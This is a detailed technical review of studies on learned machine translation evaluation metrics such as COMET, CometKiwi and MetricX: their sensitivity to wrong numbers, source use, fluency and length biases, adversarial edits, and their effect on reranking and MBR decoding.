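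COMET often selected a translation with a wrong number or name even though most of the samples had it right. In one German sentence, someone named Green leaves a band in 1970, but COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." The string metric chrF++ selected a clumsier sentence with the right year.

The researchers counted such cases by automatically matching the numbers in each output against the source and then checking the mismatches by hand. The confirmed error rate for numbers was 4.4% with BLEU as the selection metric, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model trained on DA scores, and 16.6% with a 2021 COMET model trained on MQM scores.

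MBR decoding itself could cause some of this, because it compares candidates with other samples, and COMET was built for human references. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the selection with two human references in place of the samples. For the MQM-trained model, the overlap between numbers in source and output (an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match) rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in German–English, about level with the other metrics. In English–German it rose from 77.1 to 86.0, still well below the 93.6 of chrF++. The use of samples as references therefore explains much, but not all, of that model's poor result.

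The researchers then measured sensitivity directly. They took a human translation h, made one small change to get h′, and scored both against the same 100 samples y′:

Δ = (1/100) Σ [u(x, h′, y′) − u(x, h, y′)]

For the 2020 model, the average changes in score were:

| Change to the translation | German–English | English–German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one digit of a number substituted | −0.024 | −0.011 |
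| whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
| one letter of a name substituted | −0.056 | −0.064 |
| whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| one letter of a common noun substituted | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

The scores of two human translations of the same sentence had an average absolute difference of 0.111. A wrong digit therefore lowers the score by between a tenth and about a fifth of the average difference between two acceptable translations.

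Spelling could explain part of the gap between nouns and numbers, but it can't account for the whole pattern. Changing one letter of a noun usually produces a non-word, while changing a digit always produces another valid number. However, a misspelt name is usually a non-word too and lowers the score only a little, and replacing a noun with another real noun lowers it the most.

When Amrhein and Sennrich applied the changes to ordinary system output and scored it against human references, the average drop in COMET score rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. The order stayed the same, so the weakness also affects COMET in its intended use. BLEU shows the opposite order, dropping more for numbers and names than for nouns.

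COMET penalizes wrong numbers, but only slightly. In a 2021 WMT test, it mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. But candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so a difference in phrasing can easily outweigh a penalty of 0.02.

### Retraining on artificial errors

COMET may give too little weight to wrong numbers because the WMT ratings contain too few of them for it to learn that they matter. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took rated German–English and English–German outputs from the training data, changed a number or name in each to make it wrong, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the human rating. They then retrained COMET on about 640,000 original examples and 61,000 artificial ones, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

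With the largest penalty, a damaged number lowered the score by an average of 0.393, up from 0.037. This was slightly more than the drop for a damaged noun (0.337), but a single wrong digit still lowered the score less than a single wrong letter in a noun.

The effect on selection was much smaller. With the retrained model as the utility metric, number overlap rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German, where it was still lower than with BLEU or chrF++. A tenfold increase in measured sensitivity removed only part of the problem, possibly because the artificial errors were the only changes made to a translation, while a wrong number in a random sample usually comes with other differences that also affect the score.

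The gain from adding artificial data shrank once that data exceeded about a tenth of the training set. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying encoder represents different numbers with very similar vectors, which would be hard to undo by fine-tuning.

Retraining to fix one weakness also seems to have made the metric less sensitive to a different error. The penalty for copying the source instead of translating it fell from 0.593 to 0.306 in German–English and from 1.449 to 0.852 in English–German. These drops could be chance variation between training runs.

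Metrics are usually validated by their average correlation with human ratings of whole systems, which changed by at most 0.006 in the three retrained models. A developer looking only at correlations could not have distinguished a metric that is barely sensitive to wrong numbers from one that is highly sensitive to them.

These experiments covered one language pair, one metric family and a translation model that was small by 2022 standards. They also predate COMET-22's word tagger and xCOMET's error spans and artificial critical errors. Those additions might make a metric more sensitive to a wrong year, but newer versions are not necessarily better at this. The 2021 model was trained on the more careful MQM ratings, yet it selected more than twice as many wrong numbers as its predecessor.

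### How much the source counts

One documented change in later versions is a stronger response to the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and scored each one three times: with its own source and reference, with the source of a different sentence, and with the reference of a different sentence. The average scores were:

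| Metric | Original inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

When a translation matches the reference but has nothing to do with the source, its COMET score drops by only 0.04, which fits the source's limited role in COMET's original design. Its score from xCOMET-XXL, the 10.7-billion-parameter version, drops by 0.41. With xCOMET-XXL, the reference still has a larger effect than the source in 96% of examples, but the effect is 1.5 times as large, compared with about 10 times for COMET. MetricX-24 is similar to xCOMET-XXL overall, though for translations out of English the source and reference have about equal effects.

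Gain and colleagues argue from this that evaluation should give priority to the source and treat the reference as supporting evidence. A translation is accurate if it conveys what its source means, and a reference is only one way of expressing that meaning. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If a human translator has to choose one reading, a metric that relies on the reference will give a lower score to a system that chose the other, even though both readings fit the source.

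The case against COMET is weaker when the reference is good, because a good reference carries the meaning of the source and a metric can check accuracy by comparing the translation with the reference alone. A sharp drop in the score is also reasonable when the reference contradicts the translation.

The low weight on the source matters more in MBR decoding, where the "references" are the model's own samples. If most samples share a mistranslation, a metric that depends mainly on the reference will give higher scores to translations that repeat it, and the source has too little weight to offset this.

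### Hiding part of the input

The source is the only information a QE metric has about what a translation should mean. If the metric predicts ratings about as well without the source, its predictions must be based on something in the translation itself, such as fluency.

Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, trained quality estimation models on a multilingual encoder to predict how much editing a translation needed. For each of eight datasets, they trained one model on source and translation, one on the translation alone and one on the source alone. On five of the eight, the translation-only model reached at least 90% of the full model's correlation with the true values. Even the source-only models reached 62% to 95% of that correlation, presumably because difficult sentences tend to get worse translations.

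The translations also contained cues other than fluency. Many of the English–German sentences came from software manuals, and 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark. Nearly three quarters of those needed little or no editing, so a model could predict well by looking for quotation marks. The data also contained few bad translations. In one test set, 15.8% of sentences needed substantial editing, but the model predicted this for only about one in seven of them.

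Sun and colleagues also paired translations with the wrong sources and reported that the models' predictions had almost no correlation with the correct values. As they describe the test, every mismatched pair has the same correct value, which makes a correlation impossible to compute and the result hard to interpret. The translation-only models are firmer evidence, but they show only that a model could predict these ratings without the source, not that a model given both texts ignores the source.

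Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, came closer to testing that. They trained a model on both the source and the translation, and hid one of them only at test time. Their model, MonoTransQuest, uses the same XLM-RoBERTa encoder as COMET, and their data came from a newer collection designed partly to remove the earlier flaws. For English–German and English–Chinese, the model still predicted quality fairly well from the translation alone. For Romanian–English, hiding either text clearly reduced its performance.

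The difference between language pairs suggests that models learn to rely on fluency from their training examples. The Romanian–English data contain many fluent translations with the wrong meaning, which a model can detect only by comparing them with the source. Systems for English–German and English–Chinese are better, so errors of meaning are rarer in those data and a model can predict most ratings from the translation alone. If so, the reliance on fluency would grow stronger as translation systems improve.

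Metrics overrate fluent mistranslations partly because human raters do too. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, found 145 fluent translations with the wrong meaning among 1,000 English–German test items. Under the rating guidelines, none should have scored above 70 out of 100, but more than half did. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would overrate the same translations.

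The best remedy that Behnke and colleagues tried was to train the model at the same time on a second task, separating sound translations from artificially damaged ones. This reduced the model's reliance on the translation alone without lowering overall accuracy. *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a later method that reduces this bias and also improves prediction.

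### Empty, unrelated and wrong-language output

None of these hiding tests used CometKiwi, but Zouhar and colleagues tested it and COMET-22's DA regressor on mismatched pairs. They replaced a real system's translations with well-written sentences from other texts. In a second version, they also shuffled the words in those sentences. Neither version preserves anything of the source, so any difference between the two scores comes from how well-formed the text is.

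| Output | COMET-22, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | CometKiwi, English–German | CometKiwi, German–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| real system | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| fluent but unrelated | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| unrelated, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |
| empty | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |

Fluency alone raises CometKiwi's score by 0.07 to 0.14 in these columns, but by less than 0.01 for Chinese–English, even though the output language is English there too. The score changes more when real translations are replaced with fluent but unrelated text, falling by 0.35 to 0.47. Whatever QE models did in 2020, CometKiwi uses the source well enough to recognise a complete mismatch, though errors that leave most of the sentence intact are a harder test.

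CometKiwi scores an empty German–English translation at 0.537, higher than fluent unrelated text. In 8 of 550 cases, the empty string scored higher than the real system's translation of the same sentence. Scores for empty strings also varied with the source, so part of the score these metrics assign depends on the source alone. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of empty output to 0 by rule.

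They recommend the same for output in the wrong language, which can score surprisingly well. When they replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, COMET-22's average fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Chinese translations averaged 0.536, still above fluent but unrelated Russian sentences (0.463). This is a serious fault in a metric used as a reward, but it is evidence against the idea that the metrics mainly reward fluency. The Chinese translations can only have scored above the unrelated Russian because the encoder captured their meaning.

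The metrics also respond to wording. Human references often contain "translationese", the slightly unnatural style of translated text. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced ordinary references with heavily paraphrased ones, COMET scores dropped sharply, although the ranking of systems hardly changed. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the outputs of ten systems without showing it the source. This changed CometKiwi's ranking of the systems more than COMET-22's. They didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some of the changes in rank may reflect real changes in translation quality.

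Zouhar and colleagues' most artificial test shows how training can lead a metric to reward a surface feature. Human ratings at WMT rose from year to year as systems improved. They retrained COMET with the year written at the start of each translation, then scored one test set several times with different years attached. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021", although the translations were identical. The difference is small, but so was the difference in human ratings between those years in the training data. Real translations carry no such label, but vocabulary or style typical of stronger systems could have the same effect.

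### Length

*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores fall as a correct translation gets longer. The researchers took the first five segments (one or two sentences each) of professionally edited translations from English into ten languages, and scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five. They treated all the text as free of errors, so they expected an unbiased metric to give roughly constant scores.

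All six QE metrics in the test gave lower scores to the longer passages in every language. On a common scale of 0 to 100, CometKiwi's scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points from one segment to five, and MetricX-24's fell by 4.0 to 8.0. Scores from general language models prompted to mark MQM errors fell by up to 13.5 points.

Some of this drop may be legitimate. One minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points on the same scale, so MetricX-24's drop equals one or two minor errors in the four added segments. Even careful professional work might contain that many, and an MQM penalty is a total, so it should grow with the length of the text. CometKiwi's drop is harder to justify because the metric was trained mainly on DA scores, which are not error totals.

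Zhang and colleagues traced the effect in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contain few long examples without errors, so the model learned to associate length with errors. Normalising for length during training largely removed the association. Human ratings may have a similar pattern. In *Poor Man's Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found that English–German human ratings, like COMET scores, correlated with the length of both source and translation.

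Longer passages contain more content, but a decoder chooses among translations of the same content. Zhang and colleagues tested this case separately. They used a language model to paraphrase existing translations and kept 1,759 pairs in which the two versions differed in length but both of two professional raters had judged them equal in quality. A metric with no length bias would score the shorter version higher half the time.

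| Metric | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6% | 42.2% |

If the pairs were spread evenly over the languages, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. CometKiwi's bias towards shorter English is therefore much larger than chance would explain, while xCOMET's figures are close to neutral. The prompted Gemini model tended to favour longer English. Selecting translations with CometKiwi may make English output shorter, but the test gives no reason to expect every metric in the family to have a strong effect on length.

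Zhang and colleagues also inserted errors into the first segment of their passages. In both metrics they tested this way, MetricX-24 and a fine-tuned Gemini model, fluency errors changed the scores less than accuracy errors did.

### Small edits that cost too much

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for edits that lower a metric's score too much, whereas the main worry so far has been damage that lowers it too little. They ran four search programs on 19,000 German–English translations from WMT. The programs replaced, inserted or deleted words, or altered characters, until the score of COMET, BLEURT or BERTScore fell by more than one standard deviation. They kept the edited sentences reasonably fluent by limiting how improbable each could be according to the language model GPT-2.

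Human raters scored 2,800 pairs of translations, each an original and a version edited by a search program, for how well they preserved the meaning of the reference. In 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, test year and search program, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did. In one case, a program changed "just a large pot" to "just a large casserole", and COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations while the human rating fell by 0.95.

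The design favours this result because the programs kept only edits that had already lowered the metric's score by a full standard deviation. This selected for cases in which the metric's error was unfavourable, so even a metric with balanced errors would look too harsh, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-n sampling looks too good. The experiment shows that harsh errors exist and are easy to find, but not that the metrics are too harsh on average. Huang and Baldwin also tested only one language pair, mostly on news text.

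The errors seem to be worst on translations from 2022, which were better than the earlier ones and newer than the metrics' training data. On these, word substitution lowered COMET's correlation with raters by more than 0.4. Current systems also produce good translations that differ by a word or two, and a decoder has to choose among them.

Together with Amrhein and Sennrich's results, this means that COMET can be too strict about some differences and too lenient about others. It can penalize "casserole" far too heavily and 1980 hardly at all. A decoder that uses COMET to choose between candidates may therefore reject a good one over a harmless synonym and accept one with the wrong year.

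### From a blind spot to an exploit

In these tests, word order, length and closeness to the reference's wording all change scores even when accuracy stays the same or there is none. That confirms part of the claim that learned metrics over-reward fluent surface form. But scores also respond strongly to meaning, and none of the tests shows that fluency generally outweighs accuracy. The narrower weakness with the best support is that scores fall very little after some small changes that make a fact wrong, especially changes to numbers and names.

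Selecting translations by a metric that penalises an error only weakly may still reduce such errors without eliminating them. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have a wrong digit, which lowers their scores by 0.02, and scores otherwise vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest-scoring candidate then has a wrong digit about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for a candidate picked at random. If the penalty were 0.23, the average for a damaged noun, the figure would be far below 0.1%.

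Selection makes the errors more common only if they occur together with something that raises the metric's score. If the candidates with wrong digits also read more smoothly, and this added 0.05 to their scores, they would have a net advantage of 0.03 and be selected nearly a fifth of the time, about twice their share of the pool.

Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment doesn't show whether COMET added wrong numbers or only failed to remove them. The translations selected with COMET had more wrong numbers than those selected with BLEU or chrF++, and more than the output of beam search, a standard method that looks for the model's most probable translation. But the researchers did not report the error rate of a randomly chosen sample, which is needed to answer this question.

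## How metrics and human raters weigh accuracy and fluency

If COMET-family metrics over-reward fluency, their rankings should follow fluency more closely than human rankings do. MQM makes this testable because raters assign every error a category. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits the MQM penalty into accuracy, which the paper calls adequacy, and fluency. Accuracy covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, awkward style and local conventions such as time formats. Apart from a few errors that fit neither group, the two parts add up to the total penalty.

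### What each kind of error costs

The data came from five WMT test sets: English–German in 2023 and 2024, Chinese–English in 2023, and English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese in 2024. In segments with at least one accuracy error, the average accuracy penalty ranged from 3.9 to 9.4 points across the test sets. In segments with at least one fluency error, the average fluency penalty ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points. The average accuracy penalty was two to three times the average fluency penalty in every test set, although fluency errors affected more segments than accuracy errors in three of the five.

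The total penalty depends mostly on accuracy. Ranking systems by the accuracy penalty alone puts 96% of system pairs in the same order as the total does, compared with 76% for the fluency penalty alone.

MQM is a demanding standard for COMET-family metrics, which were trained mainly on DA scores. Behnke and colleagues found that raters often score fluent mistranslations too high, so a metric could reproduce its training data accurately and still give fluency more weight than professional translators do.

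### System pairs on which accuracy and fluency disagree

Most system pairs say little about a metric's preference, because one system is better on both aspects. Shayegh and colleagues isolated the pairs in which one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. These made up 26% to 33% of each test set, or 133 of 463 pairs in all. A metric that ranks such a pair has to side with either accuracy or fluency. The averages over the five test sets were:

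| Ranking by | Sides with accuracy | Sides with fluency | Correct where the two agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| human MQM total | 86% | 14% | 100% |
| COMET-22 | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| CometKiwi | 72% | 28% | 84% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 78% | 22% | 92% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% | 36% | 94% |
| BLEU | 71% | 29% | 74% |
| AdequacyX | 65% | 35% | 93% |
| FluencyX | 22% | 78% | 84% |

Shayegh and colleagues built the last two metrics, AdequacyX and FluencyX, for comparison. They trained AdequacyX only on accuracy errors and FluencyX only on fluency errors. FluencyX takes only the translation as input.

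All three COMET-family metrics score the more accurate translation higher in at least two thirds of these pairs, and CometKiwi-XXL, a larger version of CometKiwi, does so in more than three quarters. If they mainly rewarded fluency, their results should look like FluencyX's. The human reference might explain some of COMET-22's preference for accuracy, since Gain and colleagues found COMET far more sensitive to the reference than to the source. But CometKiwi doesn't use a reference, and its preference for accuracy is even stronger.

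The metrics should be compared with the human total, which favors accuracy 86% of the time, rather than with an even split. Every metric in the table favors fluency more often than the human total does. Taken at face value, this supports the claim, but random error also pulls any metric towards 50%. AdequacyX favors accuracy only 65% of the time, even though it was not trained on fluency penalties.

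If a metric copied the human total but reversed a random fraction e of the pairs, it would side with accuracy in roughly a share 0.86(1 − e) + 0.14e of the pairs where accuracy and fluency disagree. CometKiwi-XXL's 78% corresponds to an e of 11%, close to its 8% error rate on pairs where the two agree. Pairs where they disagree should be harder, because a gain on one aspect partly cancels a loss on the other, so CometKiwi-XXL behaves much like a noisy copy of the human total. COMET-22 would need an e of 26%, far above its 10% error rate on the other pairs, so it may give fluency some extra weight.

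Results vary a lot between test sets. For English–German in 2024, the human total ranked the more accurate system higher in only 55% of the disputed pairs, while COMET-22 did so in 58% and CometKiwi in 82%. For English–Spanish, the human figure was 87%, against 48% for COMET-22 and 57% for CometKiwi. Each test set has only 17 to 38 such pairs, and the same systems recur in many of them, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

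### The standard test of metrics favours accuracy

Each year WMT tests metrics by comparing their system rankings with the human ranking. Because that ranking mostly reflects accuracy, a metric that leans the same way has an advantage. Shayegh and colleagues separate two causes. Raters penalise accuracy errors more heavily, which the researchers accept as expert judgement. The systems that happen to be in the test may also differ more in accuracy than in fluency. To measure this second cause, they compute

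F = variation between systems / variation within systems

separately for each kind of penalty. Doubling every accuracy penalty would leave F unchanged, so the ratio removes the effect of severity weights. It averaged 38.5 for accuracy and 7.7 for fluency, which means that the choice of systems adds to the test's preference for accuracy.

They then built a more balanced test from the existing ratings. For each source sentence, they sorted the K systems' translations by accuracy penalty and assigned the most accurate to one invented system, the next to another, and so on. This produced K invented systems that differ as much as possible in accuracy. Sorting by fluency penalty instead produced K more. The balanced test uses only these 2K systems, and its F values are 93.6 for accuracy and 72.4 for fluency.

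Balancing the test changed the ranking of metrics. CometKiwi-XXL ranked first of 13 in the original test, where it ordered 88.9% of system pairs the same way the raters did. In the balanced test it ranked seventh, with 80.5%. A version of MetricX that the researchers trained only on MQM rose from seventh to third, although its agreement with the raters fell from 86.2% to 83.3%. Part of CometKiwi-XXL's high rank in the original test therefore came from the mix of systems.

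The balanced test also gives the clearest comparison between metrics and raters. When one translation in a pair is more accurate and the other is more fluent, the total human score favors the more accurate one in 74% of pairs, compared with 73% for COMET-22 and CometKiwi-XXL and 76% for CometKiwi. Random error should have pulled the metrics closer to 50%, so their underlying preference for accuracy may be slightly stronger than the raters'. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the COMET family generally gives fluency more weight than people do.

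No real system behaves like the invented ones, though, since none produces the least accurate available translation of every sentence. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticise the method for this reason. They also argue that an uneven mix is a fault only if it differs from the true population of translation systems, which nobody knows. They keep the real systems and give each a weight, so that the test reaches a chosen value of

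β = Var(accuracy) / [Var(accuracy) + Var(fluency)]

where both variances are weighted. Of all the weightings that reach the target, their algorithm finds the one closest to equal weights. The average variances in the original WMT data, 0.36 for accuracy and 0.12 for fluency, correspond to a β of 0.75. Someone choosing a metric for legal texts could keep a high value, and someone translating conversation could lower it.

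### The trade-off between accuracy and naturalness

Any test against a single human total depends on how that total combines accuracy and fluency. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that no single score can capture both. They treat a translation system Q as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible translations of each source, and define

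accuracy: A(Q) = −E[Δ(x, y′, y)]

naturalness: N(Q) = −D(Q_Y, R_Y)

Here Δ measures how much the output y differs in meaning from the source x, the reference y′, or both. Q_Y is the distribution of the system's outputs, pooled over all sources, and R_Y is the distribution of text originally written in the target language. D is a statistical distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

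Naturalness in this sense describes a system's whole output, not a single sentence. Flamich and colleagues give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. The second translation is grammatical, but a system that translated every "Lehrerin" this way would write "female teacher" far more often than people writing in English do.

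Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. The theorem is that A(N) never rises as N rises, and that the curve is concave if D is convex in its first argument. The first part holds because a stricter naturalness requirement can only rule systems out, so the best remaining accuracy can't improve. For the second part, take the best systems at two levels of naturalness and choose between them at random for each translation. The mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, and convexity guarantees that its naturalness is at least the weighted average. The curve therefore lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. Towards either end of the curve, a small gain in one property requires a larger and larger loss of the other.

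The theorem also allows a flat curve, so showing a real trade-off requires a further argument. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if its pooled output has exactly the distribution R_Y. Its output depends on what people write in the source language, but natural English should be the same whether the source was German or Japanese. Flamich and colleagues conclude that an exact match is very unlikely, though their argument doesn't establish how large the trade-off is.

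To estimate its size, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT24 test set. They scored accuracy with COMET or chrF, and naturalness by how probable each translation was under the language model Gemma 2. For each sentence they kept the translation with the highest weighted sum of the two scores, then repeated the selection with many other weights. The average accuracy and naturalness scores formed a falling, concave curve, and every system in the competition lay below it.

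The shape of that curve is weak evidence for the theory, because maximising a weighted sum while varying the weights produces a falling, concave curve for any two scores that disagree about the best candidate. The human ratings are more informative. Among weaker WMT24 systems, accuracy and fluency improved together, but among the best systems they tended to move in opposite directions, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Unbabel's entry, which Flamich and colleagues describe as clearly optimised for COMET, led on the automatic metrics, but raters preferred other systems. It had strong accuracy and weaker fluency. Over-rewarding fluency should produce the opposite pattern, although one system can't establish the cause.

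The theorem cannot establish how COMET weighs accuracy and fluency, because its definitions count any metric that uses the source or a reference as an accuracy metric, even if it also rewards fluency heavily. The theorem does imply that maximising any single score requires some compromise between accuracy and naturalness, and that two systems with opposite weaknesses can receive the same score. Flamich and colleagues therefore recommend plotting systems on two axes.

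Literary translation provides weak evidence on how CometKiwi treats natural English. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) studied 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 source languages. They measured fluency with a classifier that sees only the sequence of parts of speech and estimates whether a paragraph was originally written in English. With paragraph length held constant, the rank correlation between this fluency measure and CometKiwi scores was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, an open translation model.

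Griebel and Underwood suggest that CometKiwi may partly reward translations for staying close to the structure of the source, but the correlations are tiny and the study has no human ratings. Its classifier also learned natural English from novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may give good modern prose low scores. The study found no evidence that CometKiwi favours translations that read as if they were first written in English, but a metric could still favour the smooth, conventional style of machine translation.

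### Several translations of one sentence

Reranking and MBR decoding choose among translations of a single sentence, where accuracy and fluency can be related differently than they are across a corpus. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found such a difference in MQM ratings. They scored each aspect as 25 minus its penalty and compared translations of the same source. Three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book" show the pattern:

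| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Combined penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 | 2.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 | 1.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 | 2.0 |

The first version uses "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The last uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that German typically reserves for formal writing. Their combined penalties are equal, though the first loses more for accuracy and the last more for fluency. Across all eight translations of this sentence that Lim and colleagues list, the correlation between accuracy and fluency is −0.76.

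The WMT data in the study contained 11,219 source segments with about ten distinct translations each. The correlation between accuracy and fluency was negative within most segments but +0.39 across the whole corpus. A smaller collection of translations by learners also had mostly negative correlations within segments, but its corpus-level correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

As in the two-feature model, the correlation between accuracy and fluency can be negative within each sentence but positive across sentences, because some sentences are easier to translate than others. In an invented example, an easy sentence has three translations with accuracy and fluency scores of (25, 23), (24, 24) and (23, 25), and a hard sentence has three with (17, 15), (16, 16) and (15, 17). The correlation is −1 within each sentence but +0.92 over all six translations. A metric that measured only fluency would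 therefore correlate at 0.92 with accuracy overall, yet pick the least accurate translation for each sentence.

Lim and colleagues explain the trade-off using the probabilities that a translation model assigns. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The first factor on the right reflects accuracy, since it is low if the source can't be recovered from the translation. The second reflects fluency. Among good candidates with similar values of p(y | x), the product is roughly constant, so one factor has to fall as the other rises. But in the paper's data, the sentences with the strongest trade-off in these probabilities were not those with the strongest trade-off in human ratings, so the explanation may fit model probabilities better than human ratings.

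Part of the negative correlation between accuracy and fluency ratings may come from the annotation method. A rater who marks a clumsy phrase as an accuracy error often doesn't also mark it as a fluency error. More than half of the WMT translations had the maximum score for each aspect, so many of the correlations depend on a few small penalties.

A negative correlation does harm only if the metric favours the wrong side of the trade-off. To test this, Shayegh and colleagues took pairs of translations of the same source sentence with equal fluency penalties but different accuracy penalties, and measured how much the metric's score changed per penalty point. They then repeated the test on pairs with equal accuracy penalties but different fluency penalties. The ratios in the last column are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

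| Score | Change per accuracy point | Change per fluency point | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| human MQM total | 0.995 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 1.7 |
| CometKiwi | 0.007 | 0.003 | 2.3 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.7 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.379 | 0.257 | 1.5 |

The human ratio is 1 because the total adds the two penalties. All the learned metrics give an accuracy point more weight than a fluency point. Their ratios may be somewhat too high, because inconsistent fluency ratings would make the metrics look less sensitive to fluency than they are. When the researchers rescaled the results for differences in spread, even FluencyX appeared more sensitive to accuracy than to fluency, which they could not explain.

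If the ratio of 1.7 is about right, the two-feature selection model no longer predicts a loss of accuracy. If both penalties had equal spread, choosing the highest COMET-22 score would raise accuracy at any correlation between them, while fluency would fall once the correlation dropped below about −0.6. Any loss of accuracy would need another cause, such as weak penalties for wrong numbers and names. An average over all accuracy errors can hide such a weakness, because if numbers made up 2% of those errors, a metric could give them no penalty and its average sensitivity would fall by only about 2%.

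### From ranking systems to choosing a candidate

System rankings can show that a metric gives accuracy some consistent weight, but not how that weight compares with everything else that affects a single sentence's score. Suppose the more accurate of two systems scores 0.01 higher on average, and differences in wording unrelated to quality make sentence scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 1,000 sentences, the metric ranks the more accurate system first about 99% of the time. With only one translation from each system, it does so only 53% of the time.

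## Decoding experiments: choosing the translation with the best score

Decoding experiments test whether a metric picks good translations of single sentences. Researchers leave the translation model unchanged, choose among its outputs with a metric, and ask people to rate the chosen translations alongside those from an ordinary decoding method. If selection by metric works, the ratings should rise with the score.

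### Early experiments

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) found that a model's probabilities are only loosely related to the quality of its translations, although beam search assumes that the most probable translation is the best. They sampled translations from a model and applied MBR decoding with several utility metrics. When BLEURT was the metric, raters preferred the selected translations to ordinary output but still rated human reference translations higher.

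Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared four methods of selection:

- COMET-QE reranking keeps the candidate that scores highest on COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET.
- Tuned reranking scores each candidate by a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the model's own log-probability. The weights are those that give the highest COMET scores on separate validation data.
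- MBR decoding uses COMET as the utility metric.
- The two-stage method uses tuned reranking to shorten the list and MBR decoding to choose from what is left.

They applied these methods to two large models that had won a WMT competition in 2019 and two small ones, each trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs. Reranking chose from up to 200 candidates per sentence, and MBR decoding chose from 50. Annotators rated translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). Each cell below gives the COMET score and then the human rating. An asterisk marks ratings significantly better than those for beam search.

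| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| beam search | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| tuned reranking | 0.628 / 4.33 | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / 3.90* | 0.639 / 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79* | 0.613 / 4.05* |
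| two-stage | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / 3.72* | 0.501 / 3.83* | 0.661 / 4.09* |

COMET rose in all 16 comparisons with beam search, but human ratings rose in only 11 of them, significantly in 7. In English–Russian, COMET-QE reranking and MBR decoding reached almost the same COMET score, but raters gave MBR decoding 3.66 and COMET-QE reranking 3.25, which was well below beam search. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that optimising these metrics made them unreliable for ranking systems, except in tuned reranking.

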